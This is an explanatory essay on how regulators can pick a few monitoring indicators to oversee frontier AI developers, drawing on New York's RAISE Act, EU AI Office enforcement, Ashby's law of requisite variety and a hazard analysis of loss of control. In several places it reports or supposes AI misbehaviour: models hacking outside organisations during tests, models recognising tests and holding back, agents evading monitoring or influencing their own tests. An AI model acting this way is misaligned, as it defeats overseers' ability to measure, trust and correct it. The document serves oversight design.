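# Choosing monitoring indicators for overseeing frontier AI systems

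## What a monitoring indicator is and how supervisors use one

A monitoring indicator is a measured quantity that an overseer uses as evidence about a condition they cannot observe directly. Doctors use body temperature as evidence of infection, and bank regulators use the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets as evidence that the bank could survive heavy losses. Governments and AI companies are now looking for similar indicators for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build.

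New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office that implements it is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers' filings include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, due to the office within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Suppose the office puts one official in charge of one developer. She cannot read everything the company's models write or inspect every training run, so she asks the company for five numbers each month: the newest model's score on a test of hacking ability, the share of harmful requests that the company's safeguards stop, the computing power spent on training, the number of safety incidents, and the share of the company's research code that no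 human has reviewed.

The official and her five numbers are fictional, but real supervisors are also short of time. At the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, the evaluation unit has 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If all of them spent eight hours a day reading transcripts, at two minutes each, they would read 8,640 a day. A popular chatbot probably produces that many within a minute. The policy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models there by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but even that many people would leave nearly all transcripts unread.

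### From a state to an action

The official's first number, the hacking score, starts from a question about the model's *state*, meaning one of the distinguishable conditions the overseen system can be in. She fears a state in which the model can break into a defended company network without human help. Focusing on this state alone can be a mistake, because a model that fails alone might succeed when a skilled criminal directs it or when many copies work together. A score for the solo case is weak evidence about those other cases.

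To measure the indicator, the company next builds simulated networks, has the model try to break into them 100 times and counts 10 successes, so the indicator is 10%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 6% to 17%. Repeated attempts on the same few networks are not really independent, so the range should be wider. The engineers may also have given the model poor tools, in which case more skilled users could get better results from it, and some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them. The Commission seems worried about measurement too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

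The official gets the reading from a report the company writes. On New York's quarterly schedule, a result from the first day of a quarter can be four months old when the summary arrives, and the company may have trained a better model in the meantime. The company also decides which version of the model to test and whether a partial break-in counts as a success, and the official has no second source to check against. An open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises similarly complains that Europe's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want public bodies to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

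A *threshold* is a value of an indicator that triggers a stated action. Suppose the supervisor requires the company to restrict access to the model if the indicator exceeds 15%, until she has reviewed its safeguards. The reading of 10% is below the threshold, although the true rate may be above it. She could instead require the upper end of the range to stay under 15%, and on these data the company would fail. The stricter test catches more dangerous models but also delays more harmless ones. She can use statistics to work out how often each mistake will happen, but not to decide which is worse.

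Finally she has to act, and the EU's experience in 2026 gives some idea of what that takes. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, so the reporting step worked. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can first demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act and, if the answers fall short, evaluate the model under Article 92. In October the Commission sent both companies questions about the incidents. In early December it was planning formal proceedings for that month or January,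 according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

More than four months passed between the reports and any formal proceeding, even though the companies had disclosed the events themselves. Legal doubt may partly explain the delay. Some lawyers hold that the Act does not cover a model that is still in testing. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that it does apply once the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The companies could contest that reading, and an overseer unsure of her authority will hesitate even when the evidence is clear.

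### Kinds of indicator

Every indicator stands in for something else to some degree, but the word *proxy* fits best when an overseer measures one quantity because a more relevant one is too hard to measure. The standard example in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The RAISE Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to National Law Review. Legislators use compute as a proxy for capability because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because a company can count operations before there is a finished model to test. Compute becomes a weaker proxy whenever a developer finds a way to get the same capability from fewer operations.

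*Leading indicators* change before harm occurs, and *lagging indicators* change after it. The hacking score is a leading indicator because the company can measure it before release. The count of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to New York within 72 hours, is a lagging one. Lagging indicators record what actually happened, whereas a test score is a guess about what might happen. But waiting for the harms in question is dangerous. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* puts the Act's threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Overseers can't wait for several such incidents to establish a trend, so near misses and smaller incidents are useful. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, is a lagging indicator of the damage to that company and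 a leading indicator of what a more capable model could do by the same route.

Risk managers also distinguish between a *key risk indicator* (KRI), which measures how large a source of risk is, and a *key control indicator* (KCI), which measures how well a safeguard works. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the level of a model's capabilities as the most important KRI for AI developers, and also recommends watching external KRIs such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. The New York official's hacking score is a KRI, and her figure for the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop is a KCI.

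The KRI determines the KCI threshold. Suppose criminals try to use a model for a break-in 10,000 times a year, the model succeeds in 10% of the attempts that get past the safeguards, and society will tolerate ten successes a year. Without safeguards there would be 1,000 successes, so the KCI threshold is 99% of attempts stopped. If the next model's success rate is 20%, the threshold rises to 99.5%. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends working in this order, with estimated probabilities for each step of a risk scenario, so that a developer decides how much mitigation it needs before choosing how to achieve it. The inputs are the weak point. Nobody knows the number of attempts in advance, and if it is ten times the estimate, the threshold rises from 99% to 99.9%.

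Some developers have not set numbers for their indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one company 6% for its control indicators. That company promised "rigorous security protocols" for models with frontier capabilities but did not define "rigorous", so an outsider could never establish that it had broken the promise. It did score the risk remaining after its safeguards, on a scale up to 64. According to the assessment, the company could easily have turned that score into a threshold by setting, for each kind of risk, a value that the score must stay below.

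### Supervision and fixed rules

Supervision, as Wills describes it in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, combines continuing access to a firm's non-public information with discretion over how to respond. Depending on what they find, supervisors can offer informal advice, require a change in practice, delay a product or escalate to a penalty. A legislature could instead set a fixed rule that bans the release of any model scoring above 15% and leave the courts to punish violations, with no need for a supervisor.

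The approach comes from bank supervision, which is still the usual model. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level and examine new products before they reach the market. AI firms are fairly similar to banks: both are complicated, their condition can change quickly, their staff know far more than any outsider, and a failure can hurt people who never dealt with them. Bank supervisors also have long experience of combining this sort of judgment with a formal numerical indicator, the capital ratio.

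A supervisor can treat an indicator's reading as a reason to look further, whereas under a fixed rule the reading decides the case. If the hacking score jumps from 2% to 10% in one month, a court enforcing a 15% limit would have no violation to act on, but a supervisor can ask for the transcripts behind the jump and talk to the people who ran the test. This makes a short list of indicators much less risky than it would be under a fixed rule, provided that the supervisor has the time and skill to follow up.

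Wills acknowledges that giving supervisors discretion has risks. Officials may decide arbitrarily, or grow deferential towards an industry that could pay them twice as much. Firms may not know how to comply, and hackers may target the secrets that the supervisor holds. The longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation can meet the aim, where the aim outweighs the risks of discretion, and where supervision could succeed. It concludes that frontier AI developers qualify. The last condition seems the hardest to establish, because it depends on whether supervisors can get meaningful readings.

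Current laws mix the two approaches. The New York penalties listed by National Law Review cover missing documents, misleading statements, late incident reports and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, but not alarming test scores. But the state's new office can also issue rules, and developers' fees fund it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The AI Office in Brussels looks more like a bank supervisor. An official there promised a "constructive dialogue" with companies in an interview for Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

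Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "supervision" in a second sense, to cover both control, which prevents failures before or during a system's operation, and oversight, which detects and corrects failures or works through policy. They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately needs some means of control. Indicators are part of oversight. An indicator can alert the New York official to a dangerous model, but someone must still be able to restrict the model.

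### Who oversees frontier AI at the end of 2026

Developers' own safety teams see the most, since they run the tests and hold the logs. Outside auditors and evaluators see what a contract or law allows. Illinois will require independent safety audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models but cannot order a company to change one. New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help the state's new office review safety frameworks. The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and fine providers of general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under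 the microscope* (2026) reports. The fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. In early December the Commission said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions about the summer's incidents.

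### Few numbers and many states

Manheim and Homewood offer the speedometer as a simple example of a device that helps people oversee a machine. It works well because a speed limit concerns a single quantity, which the speedometer measures almost directly. The New York official, by contrast, has five numbers for a whole company. They are still useful because she can read them in a minute, compare them with last month's figures or another developer's, and cite them when she has to defend a decision.

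But many different states of the company produce the same five figures. If she sorts each figure into low, medium or high, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible reports. Suppose only twenty yes-or-no facts about the company matter for safety, such as whether the model can copy itself to an outside server, or whether anyone reads the security alerts at night. Those facts allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different states, so on average more than 4,300 states share each report.

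Most of that sharing is harmless, because she does not need to tell one safe state from another. It is a problem when a dangerous state gives the same readings as a safe one, which is called a *blind spot*. Suppose one company's model scores 10% on the hacking test because it can do no better, while another company's model scores 10% because it recognised the test and held back, and would succeed half the time in real use. Her report is the same for both and triggers the same action. The quality of a set of five indicators depends much more on where its blind spots are than on how precisely the company measures each number.

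## The law of requisite variety and what it demands of an overseer

The New York official can receive 243 different reports about a company that has more than a million possible states. The law of requisite variety is a theorem about such mismatches from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out and named the law in his 1956 introduction to cybernetics. He used *variety* to mean either the number of distinguishable states something can be in or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. Eight states are a variety of 3 bits, and the official's 243 reports are about 7.9 bits.

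A variant of the law of requisite variety, in which the overseer's readings replace her responses, limits what any set of indicators can achieve. The original theorem depends on a condition that real oversight may not meet. Several 2026 papers on AI cite the law, sometimes for the claim that people cannot oversee a system much more complex than themselves, which is broader than what the theorem shows.

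### Ashby's table

Ashby treats regulation as a game. First, a disturbance D occurs, such as a gust of wind or a new method of attacking a model. The regulator sees the disturbance and picks a response R. A table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response then determines the outcome E. The regulator tries to keep the outcome within an acceptable set, such as the range of blood volumes in which an animal can live.

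The law needs one condition: under any fixed response, different disturbances must give different outcomes, so that no outcome appears twice in a column. A regulator that always makes the same move then passes the whole variety of the disturbances on to the outcomes. This table, with eight disturbances and two responses, meets the condition:

| Disturbance | Outcome under response A | Outcome under response B |
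|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

If the regulator answers disturbances 1 to 4 with A and 5 to 8 with B, only a, b, c and d ever occur. No strategy can get below four outcomes. Any one outcome can arise from at most one disturbance under A and one under B, so it accounts for at most two of the eight, and eight divided by two is four. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. With varieties in bits, division becomes subtraction:

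V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety." In this example, V(D) is 3 bits and V(R) is 1 bit, so the outcomes keep at least 2 bits of variety, which means at least four possible outcomes.

The bound is a best case, and with many tables the regulator cannot reach it. If response B led to eight new outcomes, i to p, the regulator would still have two responses but could not reduce the number of outcomes below eight. So under the condition, having enough responses is necessary but not sufficient.

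Ashby admitted that the law is close to trivial in simple cases. A photographer whose twenty subjects all need different exposures and distances obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He also stressed that the law doesn't depend on experiment, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table. For the same reason, no invention can break it, and someone has to study a bank or an AI company to find out what its table looks like.

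The condition can also fail in a helpful way, because many disturbances do no harm even if nobody responds. Several rows of a column then share an outcome. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the bound loosens to V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where K is log₂ k. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Principia Cybernetica, calls K the reduction due to buffering. A fencer's armour is a buffer. In Ashby's example, a fencer without armour has to watch his opponent closely and parry. If each outcome appeared twice in a column of the eight-row table, two responses could in principle bring the outcomes down to two.

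### What the readings have to tell apart

Ashby's regulator sees the disturbance perfectly. The New York official sees five numbers. Let M be the reading an overseer gets, and suppose that she chooses her response R from M alone. H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, which equals log₂ n for n equally likely possibilities and is lower when some are likelier than others. H(D|R) is the average uncertainty about D that remains for someone who knows R. I(D;M), the *mutual information*, is the average amount by which the reading reduces uncertainty about the disturbance. Under Ashby's condition:

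H(E) ≥ H(E|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − I(D;M)

Knowing the response can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E) is at least H(E|R). Once the response is fixed, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, so H(E|R) equals H(D|R). That equals H(D) − I(D;R) by the definition of mutual information. Because the overseer picks R by looking only at M, R can't contain more information about the disturbance than M does, so I(D;R) is at most I(D;M).

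Suppose again that there are eight equally likely disturbances, and that the overseer has eight responses, enough under Ashby's original bound to hold the outcome constant. Her only reading is an alarm that sounds for disturbances 5 to 8 and stays silent for 1 to 4. The alarm carries 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome, the same as if she had only two responses. More responses would not lower this minimum, because she still could not distinguish the disturbances within each group. If the alarm is wrong 10% of the time, it carries only about 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about 2.47.

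This matters for how legislators strengthen oversight. A higher maximum fine or a new power to recall a model enlarges R but not M, though it may still do some good by making companies more careful, which changes D. The AI Office's rights to demand documents and to run its own evaluations enlarge M.

The New York official's report can carry at most 7.9 bits. If all twenty safety-relevant facts about the company were independent and equally likely to be true or false, the company's state would have an entropy of 20 bits. At least 12 bits would remain after the best possible report, which is the earlier figure of 4,300 states per report expressed as a logarithm. A real report would carry much less. If it showed the same set of bands in nine months out of ten, and in the tenth was equally likely to show any of the other 242, it would carry at most 1.3 bits a month.

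An overseer can be limited by how much it sees or by how much it can do. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who receives intelligence through ten signallers. Each sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, so together they send 576,000 bits a day. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Hiring more signallers would not help him until he could give more orders. An overseer with excellent transcripts but only one slow legal procedure for acting on them is in much the same position.

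Lagging indicators have a weakness that Ashby explained with a thermostat-controlled water bath. The thermostat can't detect someone approaching with a cold flask. It gets no information until the water cools, so it depends on changes in the temperature it has to hold steady. The better it works, the less the temperature changes and the less information it receives, so it can never regulate perfectly. Small errors are harmless in a water bath. But an office that guided its decisions by the number of serious incidents, and succeeded in preventing them, would count zero every month, including the month before a new kind of failure.

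### Acting with and without information

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit on feedback control. They compared a controller that acts without looking at the system, which engineers call open-loop control, with one that looks first, which is closed-loop control. Writing X for the state of the system, C for the state of the controller and ΔH for the drop in the system's entropy, they showed that

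ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

For each bit the controller learns about the system, it can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could remove without observing the system. Under Ashby's condition, a fixed response removes no uncertainty, so ΔH(open) is zero and the limit has the same form as the limit for readings.

In the simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, a controller that can't read the state can do nothing useful, because flipping a random bit gives another random bit. A controller that reads the state gathers one bit of information and can use it to flip every 1 to a 0, which removes one bit of uncertainty.

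If the controller had a reset button that put the system in state 0 from either state, it would need no information at all. AI overseers have something similar, since they can order a company to switch a model off. Nearly every disturbance then leads to the same outcome, so Ashby's condition fails and his bound no longer applies. A supervisor who could ban all models would not need a hacking score to prevent them from breaking into systems, provided that no copies had already left the company. She needs the score to decide which models are harmless and can keep running. Indicators for AI are therefore more valuable the more harm a general shutdown would do.

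Touchette and Lloyd also considered chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow at each step. If the uncertainty doubles every step under every available action, the controller needs at least one new bit per step to stop it growing. Something similar probably holds for companies that change quickly. If the number of states a developer could plausibly be in doubled every month, a quarterly report would have to supply 3 bits just to keep the official as well informed as she was a quarter earlier.

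These results all concern entropy, which weights harmless and dangerous uncertainty equally. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to convex cost functions, under which a large error can count much more than a small one. That seems closer to what a supervisor cares about, though she would first have to assign a cost to each outcome.

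### Must a good overseer have a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) made a stronger claim than the law of requisite variety. They wrote that any regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two share a structure. People who cite the theorem often take it to mean that an overseer needs an internal model of what she oversees. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Conant and Ashby's paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

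The proof concerns a regulator that minimizes the entropy of the outcome. If it sometimes responded to the same state of the system in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state. Several responses may produce that outcome, but using more than one adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response for each state.

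*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that "model" in the theorem's proof means only that the regulator has one response for each state of the system. A regulator that merely copied the system's state to its output would qualify. So, it seems, would an office that shut down every AI model regardless of its condition. The office would hold the outcome constant and have one response for each state, but its staff would not need to know anything about AI.

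Wentworth's other main objection is that the proof implicitly assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. He shows that the argument still works with imperfect knowledge if the regulator maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best simple regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from its data and chose a response using only those probabilities, though it need not actually do this internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to systems whose outcomes are partly random.

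Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, and these also count against the popular reading. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) respond with a different theorem, which states that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. The theorem is about how an observer can describe the agent, so an engineer who examined the agent's internals might still find nothing that looks like a model.

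Wentworth proves that a regulator must store a model of the system if four conditions hold. The regulator must decide optimally. Its information must arrive in at least two batches, so that it has to remember the earlier one. It must keep as little of that batch as it can while still deciding optimally. And the later batch must determine which of many decision problems the regulator faces, with enough variety that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. What the regulator keeps from the first batch is then equivalent to a full set of probabilities over the system's states.

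No supervisory office decides optimally, so the repaired theorem doesn't strictly apply to one, but it does suggest that keeping detailed records is useful. An official who receives a report in January doesn't know whether in March she will be deciding about a release, an incident or a complaint from a rival. Keeping only the fact that the hacking score was under its threshold would let her answer one question, while keeping the score itself and the test conditions would help her with several.

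### Beer's two remedies

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, turned Ashby's law into advice for organisations. A manager always faces more variety than she can absorb, so she can reduce the variety that reaches her, which Beer called attenuation, or increase her own, which he called amplification. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies both ideas to companies that run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. These companies can attenuate variety by limiting each agent's tools and credentials, and amplify their own by automating the triage of alerts, using AI to assist supervision, and making each team responsible for overseeing its own agents.

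The term "attenuation" covers two practices that affect the bound on readings differently. When a company cuts off an agent's internet access, it reduces what the agent can do, and H(D) falls. When it condenses ten thousand log entries into a monthly average, the agent can still do everything it could before, and only M shrinks. The official has less to read, but her reading may now carry less information about the disturbance. If it does, the minimum uncertainty in the outcome rises.

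Beer's own example of bad attenuation was a hospital patient with a fever. Staff must isolate that patient at once, but a record of the patients' average temperature, however detailed, would not show them who it is. His remedy was an *algedonic channel*, an alarm that bypasses all intermediate managers and reports serious trouble to someone with the authority to act. Telukunta and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI agents, in which the most severe alerts go directly to an accountable executive. This is a reason for the New York official to ask for each month's worst result as well as the average.

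Amplification can also fail if it increases the wrong thing. Ten more inspectors reading the same five numbers would add no new information. The AI Office's evaluators would gain a lot from a filter that read every transcript and forwarded the suspicious ones. But if a chatbot produced as many transcripts in a minute as the evaluators could read in a day, the filter could forward at most one in 1,440, and no human would see the rest. The evaluators would then learn only about the harmful conversations that the filter could detect. Telukunta and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and the same is likely true of a filter built on the model it monitors.

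### Proof and analogy in the 2026 papers

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four things a person or group needs to be in control: the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, requisite variety, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with the controller's. Its standard example is a heating system, which needs enough power for a blizzard and a thermostat that takes readings often enough. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless however strong the heater was.

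Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system could do, from *effective variety*, what it will do in operation. A heater whose settings never let it reach full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety. The distinction fits the European Commission's slow response to the summer's incidents fairly well, since the Commission had many more powers than it had used by early December. Chin and colleagues do not calculate any varieties, and the distinction makes sense without any theorem. They rely on the popular reading of the good regulator theorem when they write that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, which is sensible advice but not something Conant and Ashby proved.

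Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, state the law as a formal theorem that complete control of an environment requires a regulator with at least as much variety as the environment. They treat the AI agent as the regulator and the world it works in as the environment. For an agent to complete its tasks robustly, they require both its range of outputs and its range of internal representations to match the variety of that world. Requiring variety in both seeing and acting agrees with the bound on readings. But they omit Ashby's condition on fixed responses, and the theorem is false without it. For example, an agent whose only task is to close a window needs just one response, whatever the window displays.

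Telukunta and colleagues go furthest towards a test that an auditor could apply. They write A for the behaviour of the agents and O for the oversight system, and require that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed H(O), so every oversight system satisfies the inequality. An overseer who tossed a coin to decide whether to stop an agent would satisfy it, with an H(O) of 1 bit and mutual information of 0. An overseer who never did anything would also satisfy it, because both sides would be 0.

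Their other inequality, V(human) × G ≥ V(agents), could at least fail. G is the gain from amplification, and the condition has to hold when the agents' variety is at its peak. They propose that companies treat any shortfall as a bar to deployment. But the quantities are hard to measure because the inequality doesn't specify which differences between agents' behaviour to count. If an agent can phrase the same harmless email in a thousand ways, its variety could be one or a thousand, so an auditor could get almost any answer by changing the level of detail.

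They also describe what they call a zero-touch deployment paradox. The easier it is for a company to launch new agents, the more agents it has, and the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. This growth is a good reason for a company to expand oversight along with deployment, although the number of pairs doesn't show how many of them can do harm.

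*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) uses requisite variety to suggest that a single audit is the wrong kind of tool for agents that keep choosing new paths, and calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Its stronger argument doesn't depend on requisite variety. Suppose one agent may read confidential documents about a merger and another may send messages to a trading desk. The log records each action, its time and whether the agent had permission. This log can be identical whether or not confidential information reached the traders, so no procedure for reading it can determine which happened.

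A longer log would not remove this blind spot. The company would have to start recording which information each message drew on and whether that information was confidential. Janssen has published a plan to test the idea by giving three panels of experts different kinds of record for the same cases, but the July report contains no results.

### How many distinctions an overseer needs

Telukunta and colleagues conclude from the growth in agents' variety that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". A reader could easily go further and infer that overseeing an AI system takes as many indicators as the system has states, which would be more than a million for the company in New York.

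The inference fails even as arithmetic, because indicators combine, so twenty accurate yes-or-no indicators can distinguish 2²⁰ states. More importantly, the overseer doesn't have to distinguish every state. Suppose that in the table of eight disturbances, outcomes a to d are acceptable and e to h are disasters. If an alarm sounds for disturbances 5 to 8, the overseer can respond with A when it is silent and B when it sounds, and only outcomes a to d will occur. Two bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome, as the bound requires, but one yes-or-no indicator is enough to prevent every disaster. If only outcome a were acceptable, the same indicator and responses would fail for at least six of the eight disturbances.

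So to succeed completely, the official needs, for every reading, an available response that leads to an acceptable outcome in every state that could have produced that reading. Suppose the official can only allow a release or restrict it, and restriction is always safe. The million states then fall into two groups, those in which release is safe and those in which it isn't, and one perfectly accurate indicator of the difference would be enough. Ashby's framework allows for this because his regulator only has to keep the outcome within an acceptable set. Similarly, under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, people can remain in control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without controlling everything an AI system does.

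By the same requirement, a blind spot matters most when the official can't respond to both models in the same way. If she restricts both of the models that scored 10% on the hacking test, she avoids the break-ins without finding out which one was holding back, but she also delays the honest company. If she can't accept that delay, she needs another indicator that distinguishes the two models.

Counting bits is a poor way to choose an indicator. A perfect alarm for a disaster that threatens in one month out of a thousand carries only about 0.011 bits a month on average. A figure that shows which of two equally safe data centres the company used carries a full bit if each was equally likely. That figure is useless to the overseer, even though it resolves almost ninety times as much uncertainty as the alarm.

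All of this assumes that the official knows which differences lead to harm, and with AI that is hard to know. The twenty facts about the company may leave out the one that matters. The relevant differences also change with how a model is used. Its ability to write convincing fraudulent emails hardly matters in a sealed test environment, but it matters a great deal once the model has an email account. Neither Ashby's law nor the bound on readings can identify these differences, so before choosing her indicators the official needs to work out how the model could cause harm and what she could do to stop it.

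## How to pick a few indicators from many candidates

Suppose the New York official wants to replace her five numbers with five better ones, and her staff propose forty candidates. Forty candidates make 658,008 possible sets of five, so she can't compare the sets by intuition. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. List the outcomes to prevent.
2. Trace the paths that could lead to each outcome, which safety engineers call hazard analysis.
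3. List what she could measure along each path.
4. Score each candidate for validity (how closely it tracks the hazard), delay, cost, independence from the other candidates, and ease of manipulation.
5. Choose a set, judging the candidates together.
6. Test the set on cases that played no part in choosing it.

Some data are always available, so an overseer who starts from the list of measures could end up with numbers that are easy to get but don't measure any step on a path to harm.

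### Tracing the paths to harm

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company whose coding agents write and run code on the company's own systems. The team includes researchers from Oxford and from SaferAI, a British AI risk management organisation. They had no inside access and reconstructed the company from public documents, such as developers' safety frameworks and risk reports. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm.

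They decided against estimating a probability for each step of a scenario, the approach that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends. They argue that there is no established way to divide a loss-of-control scenario into steps, that no catastrophic case has occurred, and that tests of what models tend to do are still immature. They also chose not to use fault trees, which trace an accident back to a broken part, because a company can lose control while every part works as designed.

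Their main method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from losses. They listed six, including the theft of company secrets and the loss of human control over the codebase, and then eight hazards, which are states that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Next they drew a diagram of who controls what and went through each command in it. A command can be dangerous if it never comes, comes when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, stops too soon or lasts too long. For example, the safety team might order an agent to shut down only after it has done harm, because the warning waited in a queue or because the team saw it at once but needed someone's approval. A language model generated about 250 such scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another instance of the model grouped them into about thirty types. The late shutdown suggests measuring the time from an alert to an intervention.

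A second method is to look for ways that good controls weaken through ordinary use. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive all of them, so the controls weaken together, and a problem that several would once have caught may get past them all. A model upgrade can have a similar effect overnight if the alert thresholds still suit the old model. Tests and reviewers can also gradually come to judge the agent's new code by its earlier code. When reviewers read the agent's explanation next to the code, they tend to check whether the two agree, even if they are careful and have plenty of time.

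To detect this drift, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors regularly collect figures on monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions and to the rules for sandboxes (closed environments for running code). A designated auditor would see the full data, and the public would see only aggregates, because details of the gaps could help attackers.

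The table sets the eight hazards against the official's current numbers and these audit measures. The matching is approximate and isn't the researchers' own.

| Hazard | Official's current number | Audit measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | None | Number and age of exceptions |
| The company adopts AI output without effective independent checks | Share of code no human reviewed | Sampled review quality; volume relative to capacity |
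| Only automated filters decide what human overseers see | None | None |
| Safeguards don't match the model's capabilities | Hacking score with share of harmful requests stopped | None |
| The agent works on problems beyond those it was validated for | None | None |
| The agent acts faster than overseers can detect and intervene | None | Monitoring coverage; time from alert to intervention |
| The model influences its own tests or monitoring tools | None | None |
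| The company can't safely roll back or shut down | None | None |

The official's five numbers cover only two of the eight hazards. Her count of incidents would rise because of the others only after something had gone wrong, and the computing power used for training has little to do with how a company uses its models internally. The audit measures cover two more hazards. They also improve on her figure for unreviewed code, which could be zero at a company where people approve every change after reading little more than the agent's explanation. For the last two hazards in the table, she might ask for the share of safety tests that the model wrote and the time the company needs to shut down all its agents in a drill.

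Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents describe an authority to pause or restrict a model but don't name who holds it. The documents do name an officer who can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit. Companies may well have assigned the authority to pause without publishing who has it, but an official who sets a threshold for a pause should find out who would order one.

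These lists are candidates, and nobody has yet shown that the patterns of drift occur at a real company. The researchers expect other analysts to produce different lists from the same sources. In analyzing drift, the researchers also assume that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so an agent that deliberately evaded monitoring might leave every audit measure unchanged.

### Scoring the candidates

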